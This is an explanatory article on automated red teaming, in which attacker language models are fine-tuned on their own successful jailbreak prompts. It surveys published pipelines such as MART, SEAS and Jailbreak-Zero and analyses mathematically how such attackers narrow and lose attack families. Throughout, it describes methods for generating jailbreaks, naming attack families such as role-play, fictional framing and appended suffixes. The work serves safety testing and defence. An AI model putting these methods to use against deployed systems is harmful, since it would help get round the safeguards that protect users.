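# Training red-team attacker models on their own successful jailbreak prompts

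## What is an attacker model trained on its own successes?

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before someone else does. Attacks on a language model are prompts that might draw an insult, private data or some other harmful reply. People used to write nearly all of these prompts by hand, which is slow and expensive, so researchers began to have a second language model, the attacker model, write them. The model under attack is the target model. A judge, usually a classifier (a model that sorts texts into categories), decides whether each reply was harmful. A prompt succeeds when the judge marks the reply as harmful, and the attack success rate is the share of prompts that succeed.

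An attacker trained on its own successes improves in rounds. In each round, the attacker writes a batch of prompts, the target replies, and the judge marks the replies. Developers then keep only the prompts that succeeded (success filtering) and fine-tune the attacker on them. The updated attacker writes the batch for the next round.

### One prompt, one round

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran one round of an early version of this cycle. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. The attacker was also Gopher, prompted to continue a list of questions to ask someone, and it wrote half a million questions.

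Suppose the chatbot answers the small-talk question "If you could become invisible, what would you do?" by saying it would spy on people, as it did when another question brought up superpowers. The judge, a classifier trained to spot offensive replies, marks this one as offensive, and the question goes into the training set. A question about the weather that gets a polite answer is discarded. Of the half million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) passed the filter.

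Perez and colleagues then fine-tuned the attacker on 90% of those questions and held back the rest to check the training. They made only one pass over the data, because more passes risked overfitting and a loss of variety.

In a pipeline with several rounds, the fine-tuned attacker writes new prompts in each later round. The first round often starts from seed prompts written by people. Later rounds can train on only the newest successes (replacement) or on the successes of all rounds so far (accumulation). Developers can keep the target fixed or train it to refuse the prompts that jailbroke it, as in MART, which updates attacker and target in turn.

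### Supervised fine-tuning as trial and error

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Supervised fine-tuning takes a chosen set of texts and adjusts the model's weights so that those texts become more probable. It maximises

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|x_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|x_i|}\log \pi_\theta(x_{i,t}\mid x_{i,<t}),$$

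where $x_i$ is one of the $N$ chosen texts, $|x_i|$ is its length in tokens, and $\pi_\theta(x_{i,t}\mid x_{i,<t})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $t$ after all the tokens before it. Nothing in this formula refers to quality. A model fine-tuned on recipes will write more recipes, good or bad.

Success filtering brings the judge in. Let $N$ now count every prompt the attacker wrote, and give each prompt a weight $r_i$ that is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed:

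$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\frac{1}{|x_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|x_i|}\log \pi_\theta(x_{i,t}\mid x_{i,<t}).$$

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) and the mathematics-training paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) both write the method with this 1-or-0 weight and call it rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They apply it to answers that a checker can mark right or wrong, but the same algebra applies to jailbreak prompts that a judge marks as successful or unsuccessful.

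With this weight, the attacker trains on texts it wrote itself, and only the judge's verdict determines which of them count. The attacker tries prompts at random, and the update makes the successful ones, and prompts similar to them, more likely. It learns this way without being shown what a good attack looks like. After a round with many invisibility questions in the training set, for example, the word "invisible" becomes more likely in sentences the attacker has never written before.

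If the classifier marks a harmless reply as offensive, the question that prompted it enters the training set with weight 1, just as a real success would, and the attacker will write more questions of that kind. Perez and colleagues advise developers to treat replies flagged by an error-prone classifier as candidates for other classifiers or people to confirm.

Reinforcement learning, the other common way to train an attacker, can also lower the probability of prompts that fail. In the version used in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), a prompt's weight is its reward minus its group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 prompts in a group of 16 succeed, each success has a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Success filtering gives the 12 failures a weight of zero, so they become less likely only because the successes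 become more likely and probabilities sum to one.

How much this difference matters for attackers is hard to say. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) made a controlled comparison on a quite different task, training a small model on counting puzzles with one right answer each. Both methods used the same prompts and the same checker. The untrained model solved 67.3% of the test puzzles. One round of success filtering left it at 66.9%, three rounds brought it to 70.1%, and reinforcement learning reached 77.8%. Learning from failures is only one possible explanation for the gap, because the reinforcement learning run also drew fresh samples 300 times instead of three, used more samples in total and had a larger learning rate. The gain from the extra rounds of filtering is also uncertain, since rerunning the same model on another machine moved scores by up to 2.3 points.

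Few experiments follow an attacker through several rounds of training on its own successes, and much of the evidence about attackers comes from reinforcement learning. That evidence is relevant because reinforcement learning often uses the same reward and also favors whatever worked last time, but it updates the model differently.

### Why variety matters

Developers mostly want the successful prompts to train the target to resist them, and the target learns to resist roughly the kinds of attacks it is shown. If the attacker has found one weakness and exploits it in every prompt, it can have a very high success rate without exposing the target's other weaknesses. An attack family is a group of prompts that use the same approach, such as fictional framing. Narrowing is a fall in the variety of attacks the attacker writes, and many papers call its extreme form mode collapse.

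Perez and colleagues trained an attacker with reinforcement learning and penalized it for drifting from its starting point. With the weakest penalty they tried, it drew offensive replies from a chatbot more than 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Training the chatbot to handle questions about invisibility would probably remove most of those successes but fix little else.

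*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) compared several attackers that each wrote 1,024 prompts against the same small target, and counted how many distinct clusters the successful prompts formed. An attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 91.7% of the time, with about 3 clusters. Two others were trained with generative flow networks, a method that aims to produce each prompt in proportion to its reward rather than maximise reward. The older version succeeded slightly more often than the new one, 93.8% of the time against 92.6%, but its successful prompts formed about 18 clusters, compared with 134 for the new one.

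They then fine-tuned one copy of the target to refuse the older attacker's prompts and another to refuse the new attacker's prompts, and tested each attacker against the copy trained on the other's prompts. The new attacker still succeeded 22.5% of the time against the copy trained on the older attacker's narrower set. The older attacker succeeded 0.03% of the time against the copy trained on the new attacker's prompts.

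Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, found the same asymmetry with a different broad attacker, 31.28% against 0.07%. They also measured how often four targets withstood a range of automated attacks. On average, the targets held 39.6% of the time without any training, 81.5% after training on prompts from a plain reward-maximising attacker, and 99.7% after training on prompts from their broadest attacker. The test attacks were also automated, so it is unclear how these targets would fare against inventive people. All of these attackers learned by reinforcement learning or flow networks, but the argument about coverage doesn't depend on the method because the target receives only the prompts.

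Varied attacks are of little use if few of them work. In the experiment by Kwon and colleagues, an attacker that was just given example attacks in its instructions produced 21 clusters of prompts, seven times as many as the attacker trained with reinforcement learning, but only 2.5% of its prompts worked.

### Four measures of variety

Papers on attackers measure variety in several ways, and the measures can disagree about the same set of prompts. Four harmless questions are enough to show how each one works:

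- If you were invisible, what would you do?
- If you were invisible, what would you do first?
- Suppose nobody could see you. How would you spend the day?
- What is your most embarrassing memory?

**Self-BLEU** measures word overlap within a set of texts. It uses BLEU, a machine translation score that counts how many short runs of words a text shares with reference texts. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) defines Self-BLEU as the average score when each text is compared with all the others in its set, so a lower figure means more variety. Here the first two questions score close to 1, the maximum, and the third scores close to 0. Perez and colleagues used a variant, the highest match between a question and 1,000 others, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

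Self-BLEU counts an old idea in new words as variety, so it can't detect that the third question means the same as the first. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, cites reports that the score is poor at detecting mode collapse. Tava's data on reinforcement-learning attackers suggest a similar weakness in a related measure based on shared three-word sequences. Over 24 updates, that measure stayed within 4% of its starting value, while the prompts' embeddings moved 30% to 48% closer together.

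**Mean embedding distance** is meant to measure how much prompts differ in meaning. A separate model, the encoder, turns each prompt into a list of numbers (an embedding), with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The measure is the average distance over all pairs of prompts, usually cosine distance, which is 0 for two lists that point in the same direction. Suppose the three questions about being unseen are 0.1 from one another and 0.4 from the question about embarrassment. The mean over the six pairs is then 0.25. It would fall to 0.1 if the fourth question were also about being unseen and 0.1 from the others. In an earlier experiment, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) computed this mean separately for each harmful request and divided it by the untrained attacker's mean. The ratio, which Tava calls attack diversity retention, is 1 when the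 trained attacker's prompts are as spread out as the untrained attacker's.

This measure also depends on prompt length. Among the untrained attacker's prompts in that experiment, the shortest third of pairs were 0.24 to 0.26 apart on average, and the longest third only about 0.20. Trained attackers wrote longer prompts, up to twice the original length, so part of any fall in distance may be due to length rather than strategy.

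**The near-duplicate share** is the fraction of prompts that have a near-copy elsewhere in the set. Tava counts two prompts as near-copies when their cosine similarity (1 minus the cosine distance) is above 0.95. Probably only the first two questions above would pass that test, which gives a share of 50%.

The cutoff is arbitrary, and a paraphrase that follows the same template can fall below it. At the end of Tava's three runs, the share of prompts counted as duplicates had risen to between 13% and 21%, so most still counted as distinct even though the set as a whole had become much more similar. The cluster counts of Kwon and colleagues also depend on a cutoff. They used a similarity of 0.7, and a higher setting produces more clusters from the same prompts.

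**The effective number of families** summarises how evenly the prompts spread over attack families. If $p_k$ is the share of family $k$, it is the exponential of the entropy of the shares,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

Four equally common families give 4. Three of the four questions belong to one family and the fourth to another, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and the result is about 1.75. Tava reports the entropy itself, divided by its maximum for eight families, so a value of 0.5 corresponds to $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8 families.

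This measure misses narrowing inside a family. In the later paper, Tava reanalysed one of the three runs. Between the first update and the last, the mix of families became more even, with the sum of squared shares (lower for a more even mix) falling from 0.400 to 0.277. Over the same period, the average distance between prompts of the same family written for the same request fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

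## How do published pipelines carry out the update?

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is an early, detailed account of training an attacker on its own successes over several rounds. Several later pipelines kept MART's alternation between attacker and target, but their attackers also learn from prompts that failed. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about the effect of training only on successful prompts.

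### MART, step by step

Ge and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Illinois, fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter language model, to follow instructions using about 3,850 examples from two public datasets. Both the attacker and the target started from this model. The researchers also compiled about 2,400 seed prompts, each labeled with a violation category (the harmful topic) and an attack style (the way the prompt is phrased). About 1,700 of these were for training, and the other 700 or so became a test set, SafeEval.

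In MART, the attacker reads one prompt and writes another like it. To train it, Ge and colleagues randomly paired seed prompts from the same category and style, then fine-tuned the attacker to produce the second from the first. This warm-up does not use the judge, so at this stage the attacker only learns to imitate human attacks.

Each round then has four steps:

1. The attacker reads the prompts that succeeded in the previous round (the seed prompts, in the first round) and writes several similar ones for each.
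2. The target answers the new prompts. Two reward models, which predict how people would rate a reply, score each answer for safety and helpfulness.
3. If the safety score is below a threshold, the prompt counts as a success and goes into the attacker's training set. If the reply scores well on both safety and helpfulness, it goes into the target's training set.
4. Both models train on their new data, starting from their current weights.

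Neither model trains on a prompt that draws a safe but unhelpful reply. In one example, the prompt asked for a tweet saying that a certain person must be on hard drugs because everyone in San Francisco is, and the target refused. The reply scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it was left out.

The attacker's training examples are pairs of an earlier success and the new success it led to. If $S$ is the set of these pairs, with $z$ the earlier prompt and $x$ the new one, the attacker maximises

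$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(z,x)\in S}\log \pi_\theta(x\mid z).$$

MART's update is success filtering, except that the probability of each prompt depends on the earlier prompt it was generated from. Training makes only the new prompt more likely and uses the earlier one as input. MART is therefore closer to replacing old prompts than to accumulating them, although the attacker's weights still carry the effects of earlier rounds.

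In every round, Ge and colleagues also mix in the instruction-following data they started with, to preserve the attacker's general conversational ability. They removed the harmful examples from this data beforehand, so it can't bring back an attack family that has dropped out.

A family of prompts can drop out because every new prompt descends from an earlier success. If all of a prompt's offspring fail, the attacker isn't given that prompt again. This happens less often when each success gets more attempts. A rough calculation can use the attacker's success rates in MART's four rounds (29.7%, 31.9%, 20.3% and 10.2%) and assume that every attempt in a round has the same independent chance of success. With five attempts per success, about 48% of the seed prompts would have no successful descendants left after four rounds. With ten attempts, only about 4% would.

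A family that works less often than average is much more likely to die out. If its attempts succeed 5% of the time, ten attempts yield half a success on average, and about 96% of its lines would die out within four rounds. The calculation assumes that offspring stay in their parent's family, which isn't always true. When Ge and colleagues asked their attacker for a question similar to one about illegal activities, one of its answers was a loaded question about tax cuts. A family that has died out could therefore come back by accident.

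### MART's results by round

The table shows the violation rate, which is the percentage of the target's replies that the reward model scored as unsafe. This rate fell in every round. Anthropic Harmless is a set of 2,312 adversarial prompts from outside the project.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
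| Anthropic Harmless | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| The attacker's own | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

Human raters saw a smaller improvement. On SafeEval, they flagged 17.2% of replies before training and 8.0% after round four, a fall of about half, whereas the reward model's flags fell by 85%. The reward model had also selected the training data, so the target may partly have learned to score well with this particular reward model, a risk that Ge and colleagues raise. The gap doesn't prove this, because the reward model also flagged fewer of ChatGPT's replies than the raters did (2.9% against 5.7%), and ChatGPT presumably never trained on its scores.

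The last row matters most for the attacker's training. The attacker's success rate rose slightly from round one to round two, then fell to a third of that level. The drop could mean that the attacker got worse or that the target got better, since both changed in every round.

Ge and colleagues also tried an attacker that saw example attacks in its instructions but never had its weights updated. It drew the fewest harmful replies of all the methods they compared. This is some evidence that the updates help, but the attacker was the plain instruction-following model, without the warm-up on seed prompts, and the missing warm-up may explain part of the difference.

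They stopped after round four because only about 10% of the attacker's prompts still succeeded, which made it hard to collect enough training data for another round, and because they considered the target reasonably safe by then. To go further, they suggest using human red-teamers or other attack methods.

MART probably makes the shortage of successful prompts worse, because each round's attempts start from the last round's successes. At a 10% success rate, the attacker has to make ten attempts from each of those successes to keep the pool from shrinking.

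### Pipelines that also train on failures

Diao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SEAS*, replaced the attacker's supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred text and a rejected one. For the attacker, the preferred text $p_1$ is a prompt that succeeded and the rejected text $p_0$ is one that failed, both written in response to the same seed prompt $s$. The attacker minimises the average over all pairs of

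$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(p_1\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(p_1\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(p_0\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(p_0\mid s)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the attacker from the previous round, $\sigma$ is the logistic function (which turns any number into one between 0 and 1) and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the term in brackets rises. If the update doubles the probability of the success and halves that of the failure, the bracket goes from 0 to about $1.39\beta$. Halving the failure alone gets halfway there. So the attacker can make progress just by dropping what didn't work, which success filtering never rewards directly.

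SEAS also starts each round from a fixed, largely crowdsourced set of prompts. Each seed prompt combines three prompts of the same type from this set. In every round, Diao and colleagues make 5,000 seed prompts, sample five attack prompts for each and collect five replies to each attack. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, labels the resulting 125,000 replies, and about 4,800 pairs go into the attacker's update. Because the set stays the same, a family that had no successes in one round still appears in the attacker's input in the next. MART has no comparable mechanism. SEAS attackers could still narrow their range of attacks, however, because their weights carry over between rounds.

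Diao and colleagues argue that preference pairs are better than supervised fine-tuning for both models, but they tested this only on the target, so it remains open which update works better for an attacker. Before training, the target gave harmful replies to 62.2% of their test prompts. After one round, the rate was 21.4% with DPO and 67.9% with supervised fine-tuning on the same data. After two rounds, the rates were 11.0% and 32.9%. Their results for a MART target are identical to those for the supervised fine-tuning run, so that comparison is also about training a model to refuse.

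*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses supervised fine-tuning only to initialize the attacker, teaching it to reason about the conversation so far before it writes each message. In each of three rounds, the attacker pursues 600 harmful goals in conversations of up to five turns with the target. *MTSA* samples alternative versions of these conversations, scores them, and makes a DPO pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The score combines the judge's probability that the reply is unsafe with a bonus for variety. Because the pairs depend on relative score, a rejected conversation may still have drawn a harmful reply.

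The attacker's average success rate rose modestly, from 58.1% to 61.1% to 63.9%, when tested after each round on six models that weren't being trained alongside it. Its success rate against GPT-4o hardly changed (65.0%, 64.5% and 66.5%). These tests can't show whether successes become scarce, because the targets didn't adapt.

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of its attacker, one that only follows instructions and one that is fine-tuned. The preprint mentions supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its introduction, but later describes DPO as its method.

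The attacker, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, reads a written safety policy, such as a definition of privacy violations, and writes 20,000 prompts for it. The target answers each prompt five times. Prompts become preferred texts only if the judge marks all five replies as harmful, and the rejected texts come from prompts with three or fewer harmful replies. This standard is much stricter than one verdict per prompt, because a prompt that works 60% of the time can be rejected.

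One published pipeline also ran its attacker against a target that learned to refuse earlier attacks. Over three rounds, the fine-tuned attacker's success rate fell from 48.4% to 42.1% and then 39.4%, while the untrained attacker's fell from 21.1% to 13.7%. Variety was measured by counting topic clusters among up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy. The fine-tuned attacker's variety barely changed, averaging 321 clusters in the first round, 302 in the second and 306 in the third.

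This isn't evidence that success filtering keeps attacks varied, because Hu and colleagues also trained on failures and, in the variant with these first-round scores, had removed near-duplicates from the preferred prompts. It's also unclear how much earlier rounds could have affected later ones. Each round, they built a fresh dataset against the newly updated target, but they don't state whether the attacker restarted from the original Gemma weights. If it did, narrowing couldn't have built up in the weights from round to round.

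### Pipelines that train on successes alone

Two other pipelines use the same basic update as MART. In *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained ADV-LLM, an attacker that writes text to add to the end of a harmful request. They discard failures and, after each of five rounds, fine-tune the current attacker on the accumulated successes from all rounds so far. The target stays fixed, and they lower the sampling temperature as the rounds go on.

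The judge during training is a list of refusal phrases. An attempt succeeds if the reply contains none of them, even if the reply is evasive or useless. Every training text starts with the same human-written opening, so the attacks are similar by design.

With one attempt per request, the final attackers succeeded 54% of the time against Llama 2 and 68% against Llama 3. Sun and colleagues didn't evaluate attackers from earlier rounds, so their results don't show how success or variety changed from round to round.

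In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the target as well as the attacker, so their pipeline is closer to MART. For a warm-up, they had GPT-4o extract attack strategies from ten papers on jailbreaking. Their attacker, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, applied these strategies to harmful goals, and they sorted the attempts into a success buffer and a failure buffer.

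In the main loop, the attacker reads its failed attempts, analyzes why they didn't work and writes a new strategy and prompt for the same goal. It makes eight attempts per goal on the first pass and one on each later pass, for up to five passes. Wang and colleagues fine-tune the attacker on the success buffer halfway through the loop and again at the end. The second update starts from the weights the attacker had at the beginning of the loop, because training on top of the halfway version gave worse results. They then train the target to refuse the successful prompts and run the whole process a second time.

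So failures do influence this attacker, but only as reading material. They never enter the training set, and the update itself is success filtering.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the successful attacks into families. In the first iteration, fictional scenarios and role-play were the largest family, with about 25% of successes. In the second, after the target had trained on those successes, their share fell to less than 5%. The largest families were then neutral technical language (about 24%) and indirect or hypothetical questions (about 22%). The largest family's share was about the same in both iterations, so these figures don't indicate narrowing. They show that a family's share can fall sharply because the target has learned to resist it, even if the attacker can still write such prompts.

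Replacement would have removed most of the role-play prompts from the next training set. Accumulating successes in a buffer keeps them, so the attacker retains a family of attacks that might work again later, but it also trains on attacks that the current target refuses.

The six designs compare as follows.

| Pipeline | Attacker's update | What happens to failures | Earlier successes | Where the next round starts |
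|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, MART | Supervised fine-tuning on new successes | Discarded | Used as inputs only | Updated weights, newest successes as prompts |
| Sun and colleagues, ADV-LLM | Supervised fine-tuning on all successes | Discarded | Kept | Updated weights, same requests |
| Wang and colleagues, Lifelong Safety Alignment | Supervised fine-tuning on the success buffer | Shown to the attacker, never trained on | Kept | Updated weights, failed attempts to revise |
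| Diao and colleagues, SEAS | DPO | Rejected half of each pair | Not kept | Updated weights, new draw from a fixed prompt set |
| Guo and colleagues, MTSA | DPO | Lowest-scoring conversations are rejected | Not kept | Updated weights, new draw of goals |
| Hu and colleagues, Jailbreak-Zero | DPO | Prompts with three or fewer harmful replies are rejected | Not kept | Safety policies; weights not stated |

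### When the successes run out

MART's shortage of successes could mean that the attacker got weaker or that the target got stronger. Diao and colleagues published the figures needed to tell these two explanations apart for SEAS. They tested every version of the attacker against every version of the target, using two base models, Llama-3-8B and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with the target one update further along in each column.

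| Attacker | Original target | After 1 update | After 2 updates | After 3 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, never updated | 54.9 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| Llama, updated as often as the target | 54.9 | 59.0 | 51.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen, never updated | 32.9 | 18.2 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, updated as often as the target | 32.9 | 25.9 | 6.1 | 1.1 |

Against the Llama targets, the attacker had plenty of successful attacks to learn from. The targets learned to refuse almost everything the original attacker wrote, but the updated attacker kept finding new prompts that worked and did better at the end than at the start. With Qwen, the updates helped the attacker a little in each round, but the target's defenses improved faster. If the Qwen attacker made another 125,000 attempts at a 1.1% success rate, it would collect only about 1,400 harmful replies to learn from.

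Diao and colleagues describe the Qwen results as consistent with the Llama ones, which is fair for the targets. These became much safer in both cases, but the attackers ended up in opposite positions. Both attackers were trained with DPO, so training on failures doesn't by itself prevent the shortage. With one run per base model, it's hard to know why the attackers differed.

Success filtering had a similar problem in the pipeline of Wang and colleagues. Their attacker at first succeeded on 73% of goals against a target that earlier work had hardened against jailbreaks, but this eventually fell to 7% against the updated target. They count a goal as a success if any of eight attempts works. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 7% would mean that a little under 1% of individual prompts worked, close to the last Qwen figure.

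If a round produces no successful jailbreaks, success filtering has no data to train on. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) addresses a similar problem in reinforcement learning. When a target strongly resists a harmful goal, a yes-or-no judge almost always returns "no", and the attacker has nothing to learn from. *Red-TTT* therefore scores replies on a graded scale that gives some reward for partial compliance. Its update makes the best attempts more likely and the weaker ones less likely, and it reuses the best prompts from earlier rounds. The attacker returns to its original weights for each new goal.

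With 120 attempts per goal, this attacker succeeded on an average of 72.4% of goals across four fixed targets, compared with 55.9% without updates. Success filtering could use the graded score too, by keeping each round's highest-scoring prompts even when none succeeds. The attacker would then train partly on prompts that don't work, and it is unclear how well that would go over several rounds.

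## Why would keeping only successes narrow the attacks?

Each round of success filtering moves the attacker toward whatever worked best in the round before, and these shifts compound. A short calculation shows how fast the range of attacks could shrink. It assumes that the attacker copies the filtered data perfectly, which no real attacker does, so its results only illustrate a tendency.

### The ideal update

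Suppose the attacker writes the prompt $x$ with probability $p_0(x)$, and the judge marks the target's reply as harmful with probability $s(x)$. This second probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because a target may answer the same prompt differently each time. In a very large batch, successful copies of $x$ make up a fraction $p_0(x)s(x)$ of all attempts. Dividing by the overall success rate $\bar s_0$ gives the share of $x$ among the successes:

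$$p_1(x)=\frac{p_0(x)\,s(x)}{\bar s_0},\qquad \bar s_0=\sum_{x'}p_0(x')\,s(x').$$

Supervised fine-tuning raises the average log-probability of the successful prompts. That average is highest when the attacker writes each prompt exactly as often as it occurs among the successes, so an attacker that fits the data perfectly ends up with the distribution $p_1$. By Bayes' rule, $p_1(x)$ is the probability that the attacker wrote $x$, given that the attack succeeded. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyzes the same update for any model that imitates its own successes, with the fine-tuning of language models as one example.

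If the target and the judge stay the same, the next round multiplies by $s(x)$ again. After $T$ rounds,

$$p_T(x)=\frac{p_0(x)\,s(x)^T}{\sum_{x'}p_0(x')\,s(x')^T}.$$

If one prompt works twice as often as another, its frequency relative to the other doubles every round, growing 16-fold after four rounds. Brun and Sun (2026) derived the same formula in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* and proved that the average success rate never falls and approaches that of the best option the model was already using at the start.

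### Four families over four rounds

The numbers in this example are invented. An attacker starts with four attack families, A to D, and uses the less successful ones more often. Family A makes up 40% of its prompts and succeeds 5% of the time, B makes up 30% and succeeds 10%, C makes up 20% and succeeds 20%, and D makes up 10% and succeeds 40%. All prompts in a family have the same success rate, so the formula applies to whole families.

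| After round | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | D (%) | Average success (%) | Effective number of families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 21.5 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 28.6 | 57.1 | 29.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 19.2 | 76.6 | 34.9 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 87.9 | 37.5 | 1.5 |

The first round makes the mix of attacks more even because it reduces the most common family's share. An experiment that stopped there would show more successes and more variety, since the narrowing only appears from the second round on.

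A family's share of the attacker's prompts grows while its success rate is above the attacker's average and shrinks once the average passes it. Family C works 20% of the time, so its share grows in round one, when the average is 13%, and shrinks from round two, when the average is 21.5%.

The later rounds also give up a lot of variety for a small gain. Round four adds less than 3 points to the success rate, while the effective number of families drops from 2.0 to 1.5. The attacker's success rate cannot exceed 40%, the rate for family D. Brun and Sun's general bound guarantees that the attacker gets within one point of this limit by round ten, and here it takes six rounds.

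The table assumes replacement, where each round trains only on the newest successes. If successes accumulate instead, and every round has the same number of attempts, the old successes slow the shift. After four rounds, D would have 64% of the prompts instead of 88%, the average success rate would be 31%, and the effective number of families would be 2.6.

### Why success and variety are tied together

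Russo proved that the gain from one ideal update depends only on how much success rates vary. The relative gain equals their variance divided by the square of their average. In the example, that is 0.0111 / 0.0169, or about 66%, which raises the success rate from 13% to 21.5%.

The same number also measures how far the mix of prompts moves, on a scale called the chi-squared divergence:

$$\sum_x p_0(x)\left(\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}-1\right)^2.$$

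So this update can improve the attacker only by changing its mix of attacks, and the size of the change equals the size of the gain. The mix doesn't have to narrow, as round one shows, but repeated changes in the same direction eventually narrow it.

If every family works equally well, the variance in success rates is zero and the update doesn't change the mix. When the differences are small, the mix changes slowly. Russo gives an example with two equally common options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One update raises the average success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which closes only 1% of the gap to the better option. The better option would need about 110 rounds to reach a 90% share. Narrowing within four or five rounds therefore requires families with clearly different success rates, or some other cause.

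Russo describes the update as conservative because the size of the change never exceeds the improvement, but this doesn't keep the attacks varied. On the chi-squared scale, removing a family that had 40% of the prompts adds only 0.4 to the measured change, while raising a family from 2% to 42% adds 8. An update limited on this scale can therefore easily drop common families but can hardly increase rare ones. Trust region policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method, limits its updates with a different measure, which becomes infinite if the model completely drops something it used to do.

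### When success is all or nothing

In the four-family example, every prompt from family D has a 40% chance of working on each attempt. Suppose instead that each family consists of prompts that always work and prompts that never do, with 40% of D's prompts always working. This would happen if the target always gave its single most likely reply and the judge always gave the same verdict on the same reply.

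Every $s(x)$ is now 0 or 1, so $s(x)^T = s(x)$ for any number of rounds $T$. The first update removes all the prompts that fail, and later updates change nothing. The families stay at 15%, 23%, 31% and 31%, with an effective number of 3.9, and the success rate is 100%.

Each family starts with the same measured success rate in both versions, but one version ends with 1.5 families and the other with 3.9. Developers would have to run each prompt several times to tell the versions apart. Some pipelines already do this, including SEAS and Jailbreak-Zero, which sample five replies to each prompt. If most prompts draw either five harmful replies or none, the ideal update has little left to select on after the first round.

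A set of prompts can be narrow even if every prompt in it always works. If an attacker model uses four families of prompts, and the only prompts that never fail come from one family, then keeping only those prompts removes the other three families in the first round.

### Losing a family by chance

In the ideal update, a family never disappears completely as long as it sometimes works. Even family A still makes up 0.1% of the prompts after four rounds. But real training sets are finite, so a rare family can be missing from one by chance.

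Suppose a family of attacks accounts for 2% of successes and the attacker trains on 100 of these successes. The probability that none comes from this family is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. An attacker that fits those 100 prompts exactly would then give the family a probability of zero and never produce it again, however well it would have worked later. Families can be lost by chance in this way even when all of them succeed equally often and selection favors none of them.

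In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) worked out how these losses build up when models train on unfiltered random samples of their own output. In their simplest setup, each generation draws a fixed number of samples from the last one and sets every item's probability to its share of the sample. By their bound, with 100 samples per round, an item initially expected to appear twice has at most about a 47% chance of being lost after four rounds. With 1,000 samples per round and 20 expected appearances, the chance is below 0.1%.

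Suresh and colleagues conclude that the number of rounds a model takes to forget an item grows roughly in proportion to how often the item appeared in the original data. That is reassuring for models trained on huge datasets, but attackers may train on far fewer prompts because they keep only the successes. A thousand attempts at a 10% success rate, close to MART's rate in its last round, produce 100 training prompts. If the target gets harder to attack and the number of attempts stays the same, the training set shrinks and chance loss becomes more likely.

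Selection makes families more likely to disappear by chance because it turns common families into rare ones. After four rounds, family A would supply on average fewer than one prompt in a batch of 1,000, and each of its prompts works only 5% of the time. The next training set would have about a 96% chance of containing no prompts from family A, which was once the most common family.

Repeating a training run from the same starting point could help separate selection from chance, because selection would tend to remove the same attack families every time, while the families lost to chance would differ between runs.

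### When the judge is wrong

In all of these formulas, $s(x)$ counts the judge's false positives as successes, so repeated rounds amplify them just as they amplify real successes.

Suppose family D never draws a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags 40% of the replies to it, perhaps because the target's refusals repeat alarming words. The table above wouldn't change. D would still grow to 88% of the prompts, and the measured success rate would still climb from 13% to 37%. The true success rate would rise from 9% to 9.2% after round one, then fall to 2.3% by round four. The share of false positives among the prompts marked as successful would rise from 31% to 94%.

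The errors are this harmful because they are concentrated in one family. If D's successes were real and the judge wrongly counted 5% of the harmless replies in every family as successes, the measured success rates would be closer together and selection would be weaker. D would make up 80% of the prompts after four rounds, compared with 88% under a perfect judge.

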